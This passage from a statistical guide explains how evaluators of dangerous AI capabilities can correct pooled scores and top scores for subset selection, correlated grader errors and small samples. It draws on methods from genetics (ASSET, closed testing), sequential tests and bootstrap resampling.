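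All of this assumes that the individual z-scores are normally distributed, which is doubtful for evaluations with few tasks or runs. The assumption failed badly in a case that Anyaso-Samuel and colleagues examined, with 100 people and a variant so rare that only about two of them would carry it. ASSET's formula gave a probability of about one in a million for a result whose real probability was about one in 9,000. An attack simulation that a model attempts 12 times has a similar problem, because one lucky run changes the score by about eight percentage points.

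Nobody appears to have measured how much subset selection inflates the results of a dangerous-capability suite, so the inflation figures above come from the mathematics. The nearest measurements are from ordinary machine-learning benchmarks. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) describes a demonstration in which a worthless method for comparing time series beat the standard method on all twenty datasets that the researchers had hand-picked from the archive. They add that outsiders have essentially no way to tell such a selection from an honest one made before seeing any results.

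*A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) reports a similar reversal. Across 66 datasets, gradient boosting trees were more accurate on average than logistic regression, but someone choosing which datasets to show could make logistic regression look better. Both demonstrations involve deliberate selection, and neither measures a pooled score. They are evidence that selection can reverse a conclusion, but not of how often this happens by accident.

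### Results that share an error

A pooled score can be too high even when the analyst selects nothing, because the formula assumes that the results are independent. Usually the same model takes every test with the same tools, and the same grader marks many of the answers. If the grader is too generous, all those scores rise. If the evaluators test an early version of the model to judge the final one, any quirk of that version can affect every result.

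If the errors of k results have a correlation of ρ with one another, the pooled score of a model on the alarm line has a standard deviation of √(1 + (k − 1)ρ) instead of 1. With four results and a correlation of 0.3, that is √1.9, or 1.38. Dividing by 1.38 lowers a pooled score of 2.25 to 1.63 and raises its p-value from 0.012 to 0.051, before any correction for having chosen the four results. The adjusted score would be 1.97 with a correlation of 0.1 and 1.42 with a correlation of 0.5. With a correlation of 1, the four results would be a single result counted four times, and the adjusted score would be their average, 1.13.

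Ignoring the correlation between evaluations inflates the pooled score more as the suite grows. Forty evaluations that average 0.5 give a pooled score of 3.2, but if the correlation is 0.3, the corrected score is only 0.89. Adding more evaluations with the same average would hardly help, because the corrected score can never exceed 0.5/√0.3, or 0.91. Past a certain point, evaluators learn more from a second grader or a different set of tools than from another forty tests.

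*A general framework for meta-analyzing dependent studies with overlapping subjects* (Han, Sul and colleagues, 2013) measured this effect in simulations without any selection. The simulations pooled ten studies with no real effect and used a test that should give a false positive 5% of the time. When the correlation was 0.9 and the test ignored it, the false positive rate was 52%, as the formula implies.

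Han and colleagues also found the effect in real data on Crohn's disease, rheumatoid arthritis and type 1 diabetes. The three studies used the same healthy people as controls, which gave their results a correlation of about 0.4. According to the formula, this correlation should make the variance of the pooled scores 1.8 times too large. Across almost 400,000 genetic variants, the corresponding measure was 1.86, and it fell to 1.05 once they allowed for the correlation.

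Geneticists can calculate such a correlation from the number of people two studies share, but evaluators have no equally simple method. Comparing scores across many models would mislead them, because stronger models do better on most tests, which reflects real ability rather than error. The formula requires the correlation between errors for a single model. Evaluators could estimate it by running the whole suite on that model several times with different prompts, tools and graders, and seeing which scores rise and fall together. A few repetitions would give only a rough estimate, but that is better than assuming the correlation is zero.

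Correlation and selection are separate errors, and fixing one leaves the other. Naming the four evaluations in advance would have prevented selection, but a generous grader would still have raised all four scores. Even if the ten evaluations were independent, the best subset would have an expected score of 2.0. The two errors also interact. A correlation of 0.3 between every pair of evaluations brings the scores closer together, which leaves less to gain from picking the top one and lowers the expected highest of ten from 1.54 to 1.29. An analyst therefore can't work out the two corrections separately and apply one after the other.

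### When a search is worth the trouble

There are still good reasons to look at subsets. Suppose a model's true score is three standard errors above the alarm line in two of ten evaluations and one standard error below it in the other eight. Pooling all ten gives −0.63 on average, and the model appears harmless. Pooling only the two evaluations in which it is dangerous gives 4.2 on average, far more than the 2.0 that searching for the best subset would produce from noise. If those two abilities are enough for an attack, evaluators who rely on the full suite's pooled score would miss the danger they were looking for.

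Geneticists developed ASSET because a variant may affect only one or two of the traits under study, and Anyaso-Samuel and colleagues note that pooling all the traits can then miss it. *Subset scanning for multi-trait analysis using GWAS summary statistics* (Cao, Olawsky and colleagues, 2024) presents a faster method, TraitScan, which removes the correlation between results and then sorts them to avoid checking every subset. In the paper's simulations, TraitScan did well when the number of traits with a real effect was at most about the square root of the total, which would be four or five in a suite of 20 evaluations.

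Cao and colleagues applied TraitScan to 754 traits and six genetic variants linked to Ewing sarcoma, a rare bone cancer. The method found 28 associations, eight of which had not reached significance when the researchers tested each trait separately. They present the results as leads for further research, because nobody has yet confirmed them in new data.

Searching for the best subset is better at detecting that a model has a dangerous ability than at identifying which evaluations reflect it. Suppose four evaluations each have a z-score of 2.0 because the model really has the ability. A fifth evaluation then raises the pooled score if its own score is above about 0.94, and about one in six evaluations exactly on the line will score that high by luck. In a large suite, the best subset is therefore likely to include several evaluations that have nothing to do with the danger.

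Chitra and colleagues simulated a disease outbreak in 11 neighbouring counties out of 244 in the north-eastern United States. The connected group of counties with the highest pooled score included 59 that had no outbreak. Their method, which first estimates how many counties are affected and then chooses a group of about that size, found 7 of the 11 and wrongly included one other. In *An efficient Bayesian meta-analysis approach for studying cross-phenotype genetic associations*, Majumdar, Haldar and colleagues (2018) noticed the same tendency to select too large a subset when they used ASSET on 22 traits in a large group of patients. It selected many traits on which the variants had only very weak effects.

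If a search of a cybersecurity suite picks out six evaluations, the evaluators should test each one again with fresh tasks before concluding that the model has all six abilities. They may well find that only three or four of the results replicate.

They also need to allow for the possibility that none will, because a search returns a best subset even from pure noise. Cao and colleagues therefore compared their best subsets with the best subsets from simulated data in which there was nothing to find. Five of the six variants passed this test easily. For the sixth, pure noise produced a result at least as strong about 87% of the time.

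## Correcting the p-value of a chosen subset

The naive p-value of 0.012 for the best four results is correct only if those four evaluations were chosen before the results were seen. An analyst who chose them after seeing all ten results needs the probability that at least one subset would reach a pooled score of 2.25 by chance. There are several ways to calculate this probability or an upper bound on it, and the simplest discard the most real evidence.

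### Bonferroni and Simes

The Bonferroni correction multiplies a p-value by the number of comparisons the analyst could have made and caps the result at 1. It works because the probability of at least one of several events can't exceed the sum of their probabilities. If the model is exactly on every alarm line, each of the 1,023 subsets has a 1.2% chance of reaching 2.25. These chances add up to 12.5, so the corrected p-value is 1.

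Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, proves that the Bonferroni correction holds however the results depend on one another, as long as each p-value is valid by itself. Evaluators can therefore use it without knowing how strongly a shared grader correlates their results. But it is very conservative when comparisons overlap, because it treats even nearly identical groups, such as the best three and the best four results, as separate chances of a false alarm. With 1,023 subsets, a pooled score must reach about 3.9 to be significant at 0.05.

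The correction is smaller if evaluators limit beforehand which subsets they can choose from. If they had named two groups of four evaluations before testing and then reported the stronger one, the Bonferroni correction would only double the p-value, from 0.012 to 0.024. If they had ordered the evaluations by difficulty and allowed only the 55 runs of consecutive evaluations, the corrected p-value would be 0.67.

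An analyst can also ignore subsets and test whether the model is above the line on any single evaluation. The highest z-score, 1.6, has a p-value of 0.055. Multiplying by ten, the number of evaluations, gives a corrected p-value of 0.55. If the ten results are independent, Šidák's formula gives the exact value, 1 − (1 − 0.055)¹⁰ = 0.43. Hemerik warns that this formula can give too many false alarms when results are negatively correlated.

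Simes' test uses all the p-values. The analyst sorts them from smallest to largest, multiplies the smallest by 10, the second by 10/2, the third by 10/3 and so on, and takes the lowest product as the corrected p-value. For the invented suite, the first three products are 0.55, 0.48 and 0.61, and none of the rest is below 0.48, so the corrected p-value is 0.48. Simes does better than Bonferroni when several evaluations each provide modest evidence. It can fail when the p-values depend on each other in certain ways, but Hemerik considers such cases hard to find and the test usually valid in practice.

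Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values, gives 0.35. Positive correlation tends to make the combined p-value too small, so the method is a poor choice for evaluations that share a grader.

If the analyst wants to know which evaluations are above the line, Holm's method improves on Bonferroni without further assumptions. It compares the smallest of ten p-values with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) measured the difference in decisions about whether to ship changes tested on several metrics. With Bonferroni, 23.1% of changes qualified. Holm's method and the related Hommel method each raised that share by about 4.5 percentage points. The paper still defends Bonferroni, because it gives a valid confidence interval for every metric and works with tests that analysts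 monitor as data arrive.

### Repeating the search on simulated results

A more direct method is to repeat the search on results that contain nothing but chance. For a suite in which each evaluation has a fixed number of pass-or-fail tasks, the procedure is:

1. For each evaluation, draw a random number of solved tasks from the binomial distribution, using the real number of tasks and a success rate equal to the alarm line.
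2. Convert each simulated score into a z-score in the same way as the real one.
3. Sort the ten z-scores and calculate the pooled score of the top one, the top two and so on up to all ten. Keep the highest.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 100,000 times and count how often the highest pooled score is at least 2.25.
5. Add one to the count and divide by 100,001. The result is the corrected p-value. (Adding one treats the real suite as one of the draws, so the p-value can never be zero.)

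The simulated model is exactly on every alarm line because that is the harmless model most likely to cause a false alarm. A model below the line on some evaluations would reach 2.25 less often.

For the invented suite, the normal approximation from the previous section (an average of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.72) gives a corrected p-value of about 0.36. The true value can't exceed about 0.41, because the upper limit given there for the best subset's score reaches 2.25 41% of the time. So a harmless model would produce some subset scoring at least as high as the "best four" in more than a third of suites. By the same approximation, the best subset needs a pooled score of about 3.2 to be significant at 0.05. A group named in advance would need only 1.64, while the Bonferroni correction would require 3.9.

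This simulation also covers analysts who didn't search systematically. If someone picked four results because they seemed to belong together, the simulation can't reproduce that judgment. But the pooled score of whichever subset they picked can't be higher than the best subset's, so the p-value for the full search is an upper bound on the correct one. To correct for other choices made after seeing the results, such as moving an alarm threshold or dropping a grader, the simulation would have to include those choices too.

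Zhao and Thalamuthu (2011), in *Gene-based multiple trait analysis for exome sequencing data*, used the same idea in genetics. They tested genes against every combination of at least two of four traits and picked the combination with the smallest p-value. They then shuffled the trait data 1,000 times and repeated the selection each time. The corrected p-value is the share of shuffles whose smallest p-value was no larger than the one from the real data.

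Their results also show that a search can make a real effect harder to detect. For one gene that mainly affected a single trait, a test of that trait alone detected the gene in 72% of simulated datasets, compared with 53% for the corrected search. Evaluators who know beforehand which evaluations matter should therefore name them before testing, because they will miss fewer real dangers than if they search and then correct.

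#### Small evaluations

Simulating numbers of solved tasks, rather than normal z-scores, matters most when an evaluation has few attempts. The normal curve can then give a p-value that is much too low, and a search for the best subset favours such results. Suppose the alarm line is a 10% success rate and the model succeeds in 4 of 12 attempts. The z-score is 2.7, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.0035 on the normal curve. The exact binomial probability of four or more successes is 0.026, about seven times higher.

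#### Correlated results

The procedure above treats the evaluations as independent. If evaluators have estimated the correlations between errors, they can draw ten normal values with those correlations in step 1 and convert each into the number of solved tasks at the same percentile of that evaluation's binomial distribution. The p-value then accounts for the correlations, as long as they calculate the pooled score the same way for the real and simulated suites.

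They can skip that estimate if they have repeated the whole suite with different prompts, tools and graders, as suggested earlier. For each run, they record how far each of the ten scores is above or below its alarm line. They then choose some of the runs, reverse the sign of all ten distances in those runs, average each evaluation's distances over all the runs and search for the best subset again. Doing this for every possible choice of runs shows how high the best subset would score by chance. Because the ten distances in a run change sign together, a prompt that raised four scores at once still moves those four together.

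This is a version of the sign-flipping test that Hemerik describes. Ronald Fisher used it in 1935 on Charles Darwin's measurements of maize plants. The test requires independent runs with errors that are equally likely to be positive or negative. It also requires enough runs. Six runs give 64 patterns of signs, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/64, or 0.016. With four runs it is 1/16, or 0.0625, so no result can be significant at 0.05. And if the same grader is too generous in every run, the test can't distinguish the grader's error from ability.

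### ASSET and its formula

Geneticists often need p-values far below 0.05, which are slow to estimate by plain simulation. *Meta-analysis of Immunochip data of four autoimmune diseases* simulated 300 million sets of four normal scores to find how high the best combination would score by chance. ASSET, the search method mentioned earlier, replaces the simulation with a formula. *A subset-based approach improves power and interpretation for the combined analysis* (2012) introduced ASSET, applied it to six cancers, and suggested that it would be useful outside genetics too.

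The Bonferroni correction adds up, over all 1,023 subsets, the probability that each subset's pooled score exceeds a given value. ASSET's formula adds up the probability that each subset's score exceeds that value and is also higher than the scores of all its neighbours, which are the subsets made by adding or dropping one evaluation. When a group of evaluations scores high by chance, it raises the scores of many overlapping subsets, but usually only one of them scores higher than all its neighbours, so the formula counts the group about once. The formula is an approximation because it treats the comparisons with the neighbours as independent once the subset's own score is known.

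Anyaso-Samuel and colleagues checked the formula against simulations. Earlier checks had stopped at p-values of about 0.001, while geneticists rely on values below 0.0000001. The table shows some of their results for ten independent studies with no real effect. In these results, the search counts strong negative scores as well as positive ones. The Bonferroni figures come from the normal curve, not from their study.

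| Best pooled score, positive or negative | Simulated p-value | ASSET's formula | Bonferroni over 1,023 subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.63 | 0.031 | 0.041 | 0.29 |
| 4.48 | 0.0015 | 0.0018 | 0.0076 |
| 5.33 | 0.000031 | 0.000035 | 0.00010 |

In the first row, ASSET's formula is slightly too cautious, while Bonferroni is more than nine times too high. ASSET's formula becomes more accurate further out, so evaluators can use it instead of a simulation when scores are normal. But when Majumdar and colleagues simulated five independent studies with a procedure meant to keep false findings to 10% of the total, about 47% of ASSET's findings were false. In their other settings, the share stayed close to 10% or below it.

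The formula is much less accurate when scores are not normal, as the earlier example of a rare variant showed. Anyaso-Samuel and colleagues also found large errors at less extreme levels. For a gene that is inactive in many cells, with 100 people and a rare variant, the formula gave a p-value of 0.00047 when the correct one was 0.0067, about 14 times as high. With very common variants, the formula's p-value can instead be too high, and for another gene it was too high by a factor of about 20. In real data from 129 women, most of the formula's p-values were close to the correct ones, but a few were wrong by a factor of about 100,000.

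The formula is more accurate with a larger sample, but it can still be wrong when an event is rare. With 981 people, it was accurate for common variants, but its p-value for one gene and a rare variant was about 50 times too low. The same problem could arise in a dangerous-capability suite with an attack simulation that harmless models almost never complete. In that case, evaluators should simulate the counts themselves instead of using the formula, even if they have a few hundred attempts.

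Anyaso-Samuel and colleagues use importance sampling for p-values too small to estimate by plain simulation. They simulate suites in which a randomly chosen subset has a real effect, so that high scores are common, then weight each suite to correct for how much rarer it would be under the null hypothesis. In one case with seven studies, about 550 of these suites were as informative as 220,000 ordinary ones. Evaluators don't need this method if they only want to know whether a p-value is below 0.05.

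The software is free, and *Package 'ASSET'*, by Bhattacharjee, Qi and colleagues, describes options for entering a table of correlations, restricting which subsets the search may consider, and calculating the p-value by the formula, importance sampling or Bonferroni. Importance sampling is practical for up to ten studies, the size of the invented suite. By default, the software also searches for strong negative results, so evaluators looking only for danger should choose the one-sided search and the one-sided test.

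### Bounds that hold for every subset

A corrected p-value below 0.05 for the best subset means that the model is probably above the line on at least one evaluation in the suite. It doesn't show how many evaluations in the subset reflect a real ability. With the method in *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research* (Goeman and Solari, 2011), the analyst can choose any subset after seeing the results and get a minimum number of evaluations in it on which the model is truly above the line. These minimums are correct for all subsets at once, with 95% confidence.

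The method relies on closed testing, which Marcus, Peritz and Gabriel published in 1976. For every group of evaluations, the analyst tests the null hypothesis that the model is at or below the line on every evaluation in the group. A group counts as significant only if this hypothesis is rejected for the group itself and for every larger group that contains it.

Suppose a suite has three independent evaluations, A, B and C, with z-scores of 3.0, 1.4 and 1.3. The analyst tests each group by checking whether its pooled score is at least 1.64.

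| Group | Pooled score | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 3.29 | yes |
| A and B | 3.11 | yes |
| A and C | 3.04 | yes |
| B and C | 1.91 | yes |
| A | 3.00 | yes |
| B | 1.40 | no |
| C | 1.30 | no |

A is significant because it passes and so does every group that contains it. Neither B nor C is significant alone, but the two together are. The analyst can therefore conclude that the model is above the line on A and on at least one of B and C, without knowing which. With Bonferroni or Holm, the analyst would have found only A.

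A single 5% error rate covers every subset because all the minimums depend on one test, that of the group of all evaluations on which the model is truly at or below the line. The analyst doesn't know which evaluations these are, but the test has at most a 5% chance of passing by mistake. If it doesn't pass, no smaller group inside that group can count as significant either, and all the minimums are correct. Looking at more subsets therefore adds no risk, and *Simultaneous Control of All False Discovery Proportions in Large-Scale Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2016) points out that the analyst can revise the choice as often as desired.

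For the ten invented results, the pooled score of the full suite is 0.32, which fails the test. Every other group is part of the full suite, so none can count as significant, and the minimum is zero for all 1,023 subsets, including the best four.

The result of closed testing can depend on which test is used for each group. Suppose the model with two dangerous abilities in the earlier example has z-scores of 3.0 on those two evaluations and −1.0 on the other eight. The full suite's pooled score is negative, so closed testing with pooled scores finds nothing significant. If the analyst instead tests each group by applying Bonferroni to its smallest p-value, closed testing becomes Holm's method. The two strong results have p-values of 0.00135, below the limits of 0.05/10 and 0.05/9, so both are significant. Evaluators should choose pooled scores if they expect a general ability to show up weakly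 in many evaluations, and Holm if they are worried about a few strong abilities. They have to decide before testing, because trying both and reporting the more alarming result is another form of selection.

No fundamentally different method would avoid this choice. *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) cites a proof that any method with this guarantee either can be produced by closed testing or can be improved on by another method. But closed testing needs a complete list of evaluations fixed in advance, so it can't protect a reader from results that the evaluators never reported.

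A conclusion such as "at least two of these four" is less precise than a list of abilities, but it can be more robust to bias. In *Simultaneous Inference for False Discovery Proportions under Sensitivity Models for Observational Studies*, Lin and Fogarty (2025) studied the long-term effects of childhood abuse and asked how strong a hidden bias would have to be to overturn each finding. The finding that abuse affects at least half of a group of outcomes, including drinking and anger, withstood more bias than the finding for any single outcome in the group. Evaluators worried about a flawed grader could similarly ask how much it would have to inflate the scores to weaken their conclusion from "at least two" to "at least one".

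### Three claims and the corrections they need

So far the claim has been that a dangerous capability is present, but evaluators also claim that capabilities are absent. To support a claim of absence, they try to reject the null hypothesis that the model's success rate is at or above some threshold. They then need to guard against calling a dangerous model safe. Whether several tests need a correction depends on what the evaluators want to conclude from them.

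The claim **"at least one of these capabilities is present"** needs a correction, as in drug trials where any one successful outcome is enough. If a harmless model is exactly at the danger threshold in ten independent evaluations, and evaluators test each at the 5% level, they will make this claim by mistake about 40% of the time. The claim that a best subset shows danger is also of this kind.

Evaluators also need a correction when they claim, separately for each of several capabilities, that the capability is absent. Suppose a model is exactly at the danger threshold for all ten capabilities. If evaluators test each at the 5% level and publish a list of those they have ruled out, the list has a 40% chance of containing at least one error. With the Bonferroni correction, they would test each capability at the 0.5% level, which keeps the chance of any error to 5%.

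The claim **"All of these capabilities are absent"** requires every test to pass at the 5% level, but no further correction. If the claim is false, the model has at least one of the capabilities, and the test for that capability has at most a 5% chance of passing by mistake. The chance that all ten tests pass can't be higher than that. Hemerik uses the same reasoning for tests of whether two treatments are equivalent, where researchers have to show both that the difference is not too large and that it is not too small.

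Ruling out all ten capabilities together requires weaker evidence for each than ruling them out one at a time. Evaluators who claim that all ten are absent must drop the whole claim if even one test fails to rule out its capability. Those who make separate claims would still publish the other nine, and each of those nine claims has its own chance of being wrong.

Evaluators therefore can't test ten capabilities at the 5% level, see one test fail, and announce without a correction that the other nine are "all absent", because they would have chosen the nine after seeing the results.

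### How many failures show that a capability is absent

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, ICML 2026) treat this as a problem of sample size. They argue that current practice readily produces evidence that a model can do something, but rarely produces rigorous evidence that the model can't do it at a rate that matters for policy.

The simplest case is a model that never succeeds. If its true success rate were 5%, it would fail n independent trials in a row with probability 0.95ⁿ. This first falls below 0.05 at n = 59, so 59 straight failures show, at the 5% significance level, that the success rate is below 5%. In general, the number of straight failures needed is log α / log(1 − ε), rounded up, where α is the significance level and ε is the success rate to rule out. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential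 Binary Models* (2026) uses this formula as a stopping rule for rare events.

If evaluators want to make separate claims about ten capabilities, Bonferroni lowers α from 0.05 to 0.005 and raises the number of trials needed for each capability from 59 to 104. The number of trials less than doubles, although α is ten times stricter, because each additional failure multiplies the p-value by 0.95. For the single claim that all ten capabilities are absent, 59 trials each are enough.

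The formula also works in reverse. After n failures and no successes, the highest success rate still compatible with the results is 1 − α^(1/n), as *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) notes. The UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-6.2 Astra 12 attempts on its hardest network. At α = 0.05, a model that failed all 12 could still have a success rate as high as 22%, or about one break-in every five attempts.

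Requiring no successes makes the test hard to pass. A model with a true success rate of 1%, well below the 5% threshold, has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 trials without a success. With ten such capabilities, its chance of passing all ten tests is about 0.3%. Evaluators can fix this by running more trials and allowing a few successes. With 181 trials and up to four successes allowed, the error rate is still 5%, but the same model passes one test 96% of the time and all ten 69% of the time.

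Bukkapatnam and Karuturi reduce the number of trials with Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test (SPRT). The evaluator updates a likelihood ratio after each trial and stops when it strongly favours either hypothesis. They report that when the capability is absent, the SPRT needs up to 40% fewer trials on average than a test with a fixed number of trials and the same guarantees.

Suppose, for example, that the evaluator compares a success rate of 5% with one of 1% and accepts a 5% chance of error in each direction. Each failure multiplies the likelihood ratio in favour of 1% by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, and each success divides it by 5. The evaluator declares the capability absent when the ratio reaches 19, and gives up on ruling it out when the ratio falls to 1/19. A model that always fails reaches 19 after 72 trials, and each success adds about 40 more. If the true rate is 1%,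 the test takes roughly 115 trials on average, about 37% fewer than the 181 in the fixed plan.

Stopping early is safe only if the evaluator uses a rule designed for it. Someone who checks an ordinary p-value after every trial and stops as soon as it is below 0.05 has many chances to get a low p-value by luck, as does someone who searches through subsets.

Savings can be larger when evaluators want to estimate a score rather than rule out a capability. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied sequential testing to a public leaderboard for models that process images and text. This cut computing costs by 80% in one setting that allowed a confidence interval 2.5 points wide.

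All these numbers assume independent trials that represent the threat. If a model fails the same task 59 times with the same prompt, this is good evidence about that task and prompt, but a different prompt might succeed at once. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski study when a limited set of tests can support a claim about a whole family of tasks. When the tasks come from several environments, the number of tests needed depends on how much the environments differ. Evaluators who want to rule out a capability in general should therefore spread their trials over many tasks and elicitation methods.

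The threshold also has to fit the threat. An attacker who can try hundreds of times may be satisfied with a 1% success rate, and ruling out that rate takes 299 trials without a success, five times as many as ruling out 5%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations had reported that a capability was absent after too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims.

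## Correcting the score of the highest evaluation

A corrected p-value shows how easily chance could produce a result, but not how capable the model is. Evaluators need the score to judge capability, because a model that solves 39% of a set of attack tasks may need stricter safeguards than one that solves 31%. They may have to report the highest of several scores when one route to harm is enough to make a model dangerous. That score is too high on average, and correcting the p-value does not lower it.

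In an invented suite of ten evaluations with 100 tasks each, the model's true success rate is 30% on every evaluation and the alarm line is 35%. Each score has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or 4.6 percentage points. The highest of ten independent scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true rate, at about 37%. In about 71% of such suites, at least one score is above the alarm line. The usual 95% confidence interval around the highest score doesn't correct for this, because it lies entirely above the true rate in about 22% of suites instead of the intended 2.5%.

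Adding tasks would reduce the overshoot slowly, because halving it takes four times as many tasks. Reducing it from 7 points to 1 would take about 5,000 tasks per evaluation. Evaluators can instead split the tasks, resample them or shrink the scores.

### Two ways to be wrong about the highest score

In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) study companies that test several versions of a product and adopt the one with the best result. They point out that the winner's score can differ from the winner's own true value, or from the true value of the best option, which may not have won.

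The difference appears if the model's true rate is instead 40% on one evaluation and 30% on the other nine. The 40% evaluation scores highest about 72% of the time, and the highest score averages about 41%, only 1 point above the model's best true rate. But the evaluation that scores highest has an average true rate of only 37.2%, so its score is 3.8 points too high on average. The 2.8-point gap between 40% and 37.2% is what Berman and colleagues call regret, the average amount lost by picking an option that isn't the best.

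The claim "the model solves 41% of the tasks in this evaluation" therefore needs a larger correction than the claim "the model's strongest ability is at about 41%". Most corrections are designed for the first claim, so evaluators who apply them to the second will understate the danger.

When the evaluation with the lower true rate scores highest, its score is especially likely to be too high. *MUSE* (Xu, Qian and Gao, 2025) gives a formula for the average overshoot when two evaluations have the same standard error s and true rates that differ by g. Let d = g/(s√2). If the evaluation with the higher true rate scores highest, its score is too high by (s/√2) × φ(d)/Φ(d) on average. If the other one does, Φ(−d) replaces Φ(d), which makes the overshoot larger. With true rates of 50% and 60% and a standard error of 5 points, the average overshoot is 0.6 points when the 60% evaluation scores highest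 and 6.6 points when the 50% one does. The 50% evaluation scores highest only 8% of the time, but those cases account for half of the overall average overshoot. The formula requires the true gap g, so evaluators would have to estimate g before using the formula to correct a score.

### Choosing on some tasks and scoring on others

The most direct remedy is to split each evaluation's 100 tasks at random into two halves, pick the evaluation with the highest score on the first half, and report its score on the second half. Luck on the first 50 tasks doesn't affect the score on the other 50, so if all ten true rates are 30%, the reported score averages 30%.

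Splitting the tasks in half raises the standard error of the score from 4.6 points to 6.5, because the score comes from only 50 tasks. It also makes the evaluators worse at choosing an evaluation. In the suite with one real skill, they would pick the right evaluation only 52% of the time, compared with 72% when they use all the tasks. The reported score would average 35%, which is correct for the evaluations they pick but 5 points below the model's best true rate.

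Cross-fitting recovers some of the lost precision by repeating the procedure with the halves swapped and averaging the two results. If a different evaluation scores highest in each half, the average doesn't describe either one. In simulations with two options, Berman and colleagues found that cross-fitting had the least bias when the options were equal or nearly so. When one was far ahead, the uncorrected score did best, because the right option nearly always won and there was little bias to remove.

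If evaluators can get new tasks, they should use all 100 existing tasks to choose the top evaluation and then rerun it on 100 fresh ones. This adds only 10% to the size of the suite and keeps the better choice that comes from using all 100 tasks. In the suite with one real skill, the rerun score would average 37%. Rerunning the top three would be better, since the 40% evaluation is among them about 92% of the time.

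*MUSE* treats dividing a fixed budget between choosing an evaluation and measuring its score as a single problem. Choosing well requires spreading tests fairly evenly across the evaluations, while measuring well requires more tests of the likely winner. The proposed design minimises the squared gap between the options times the probability of a wrong choice, plus the variance of the final estimate. A wrong choice between two nearly equal evaluations therefore counts for little.

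Splitting removes only the luck that differs between the halves, so a generous grader still inflates the score on the second half. Near-copies of the same task should go into the same half, or a lucky solution will count in both. Evaluators also need to count actual successes on the second half rather than estimate them with a model. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) describes a case in which a statistical model's estimate of a chosen policy's benefit can be far too optimistic, even though the model is accurate and the analysts split their data.

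#### Separate tasks for elicitation

Evaluators should similarly tune elicitation on a development set of tasks and take the score from a separate test set. If the model scores much higher on the development set, they have probably fitted the elicitation to those tasks. Some failures on the test set will be trivial, such as a crash or a refusal that a little more training would remove. Evaluators can fix these and rerun the task, because an attacker could fix them too. They should not fix failures of reasoning, because doing so would tune the elicitation to the test set.

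Using a test set prevents lucky tuning from inflating each evaluation's score, but it doesn't correct for choosing among evaluations. If a suite has ten evaluations, each with its own test set, and the model's true rate is 30% on all of them, the highest of the ten test scores is still about 7 points too high. Scores are inflated in the same way when a developer privately tests many versions of a model and publishes the best result.

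### Estimating the overshoot by resampling

Instead of setting tasks aside, evaluators can use all of them for the score and estimate how much of it is luck. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, do this for public leaderboards, which rank many AI models on the same tasks. Their method is a form of the bootstrap, which treats the tasks in hand as a stand-in for all possible tasks and draws new samples from them. For a leaderboard with N tasks, it works like this:

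1. Draw m tasks at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, and keep every model's result on each task drawn.
2. Find the model with the highest score on the drawn tasks.
3. Subtract that model's score on all N tasks from its score on the drawn tasks.
4. Repeat this thousands of times, average the differences and multiply by √(m/N).

The result is the estimated overshoot of first place:

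overshoot = √(m/N) × average of (winner's score on the drawn tasks − winner's score on all N tasks)

The last factor corrects for small samples being noisier than the full set. Noise falls with the square root of the number of tasks, so multiplying by √(m/N) rescales the estimate to the full leaderboard.

An ordinary bootstrap draws as many tasks as there are in the evaluation, but that underestimates the overshoot when models are close. Suppose two models are equally good and one happens to be 2 points ahead. The bootstrap resamples from the observed results, so the 2 points count as a real lead and that model scores highest in too many resamples. Drawing fewer tasks makes the noise in each resample larger relative to the accidental lead. Xu and colleagues draw m = N^0.9 tasks, rounded down, which is 268 out of 500.

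Applying the method to 14 benchmarks lowered the top score by between 0.09 and 3.86 points. The largest adjustment was for a test of instruction following with only 50 tasks and 81 models. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software engineering tasks, the two tied leaders dropped 0.9 points, from 79.2% to 78.3%. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

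To check the correction, the researchers repeatedly split each benchmark in half, ranked the models on one half and scored them again on the other. The top score was off by 2.38 points on average before the correction and 0.73 after it. (Half a benchmark has about 1.4 times the overshoot of a full one, so these figures are larger than they would be for the full leaderboards.)

They also simulated 100 leaderboards modelled on SWE-bench Verified, for which they knew the true scores. This allowed them to compare several methods:

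| Method | Average overshoot left | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.41 points | 1.97 points |
| Bootstrap with fewer tasks | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| Repeated splitting | 0.06 | 1.64 |
| Shrinkage | 1.10 | 1.75 |

The typical error is the root mean squared error, which counts both bias and random variation. Repeated splitting removed the most bias, but its correction varied more from one leaderboard to the next. It uses 200 random splits to estimate the overshoot, scales that estimate to the full number of tasks and subtracts it from the full score, rather than replacing the full score with one from half the tasks.

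The bootstrap can also overcorrect. When Xu and colleagues simulated two models with true scores of 50% and 60% on 500 tasks, the real overshoot was less than 0.01 points, but the bootstrap subtracted 0.18. With resamples of only 41 tasks, it subtracted 0.82. Underrating the winner matters little on a leaderboard, but in a dangerous-capability suite it would make a model with one outstanding ability look safer than it is.

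#### From many models to many evaluations

A leaderboard compares many models on the same tasks, while a suite compares one model's results on different evaluations. This difference changes the method in three ways.

Evaluations don't share tasks, so evaluators have to resample each one separately. Berman and colleagues do something similar for experiments in which each person sees only one version of a product. In their simulations, the smallest resamples, about 7 people out of 100, often made the estimate too low.

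Alarm lines can also differ between evaluations. If evaluators choose the evaluation that is furthest above its own line, they have to use the same rule to choose in every resample. If they choose by z-score, they need to recalculate the z-scores each time.

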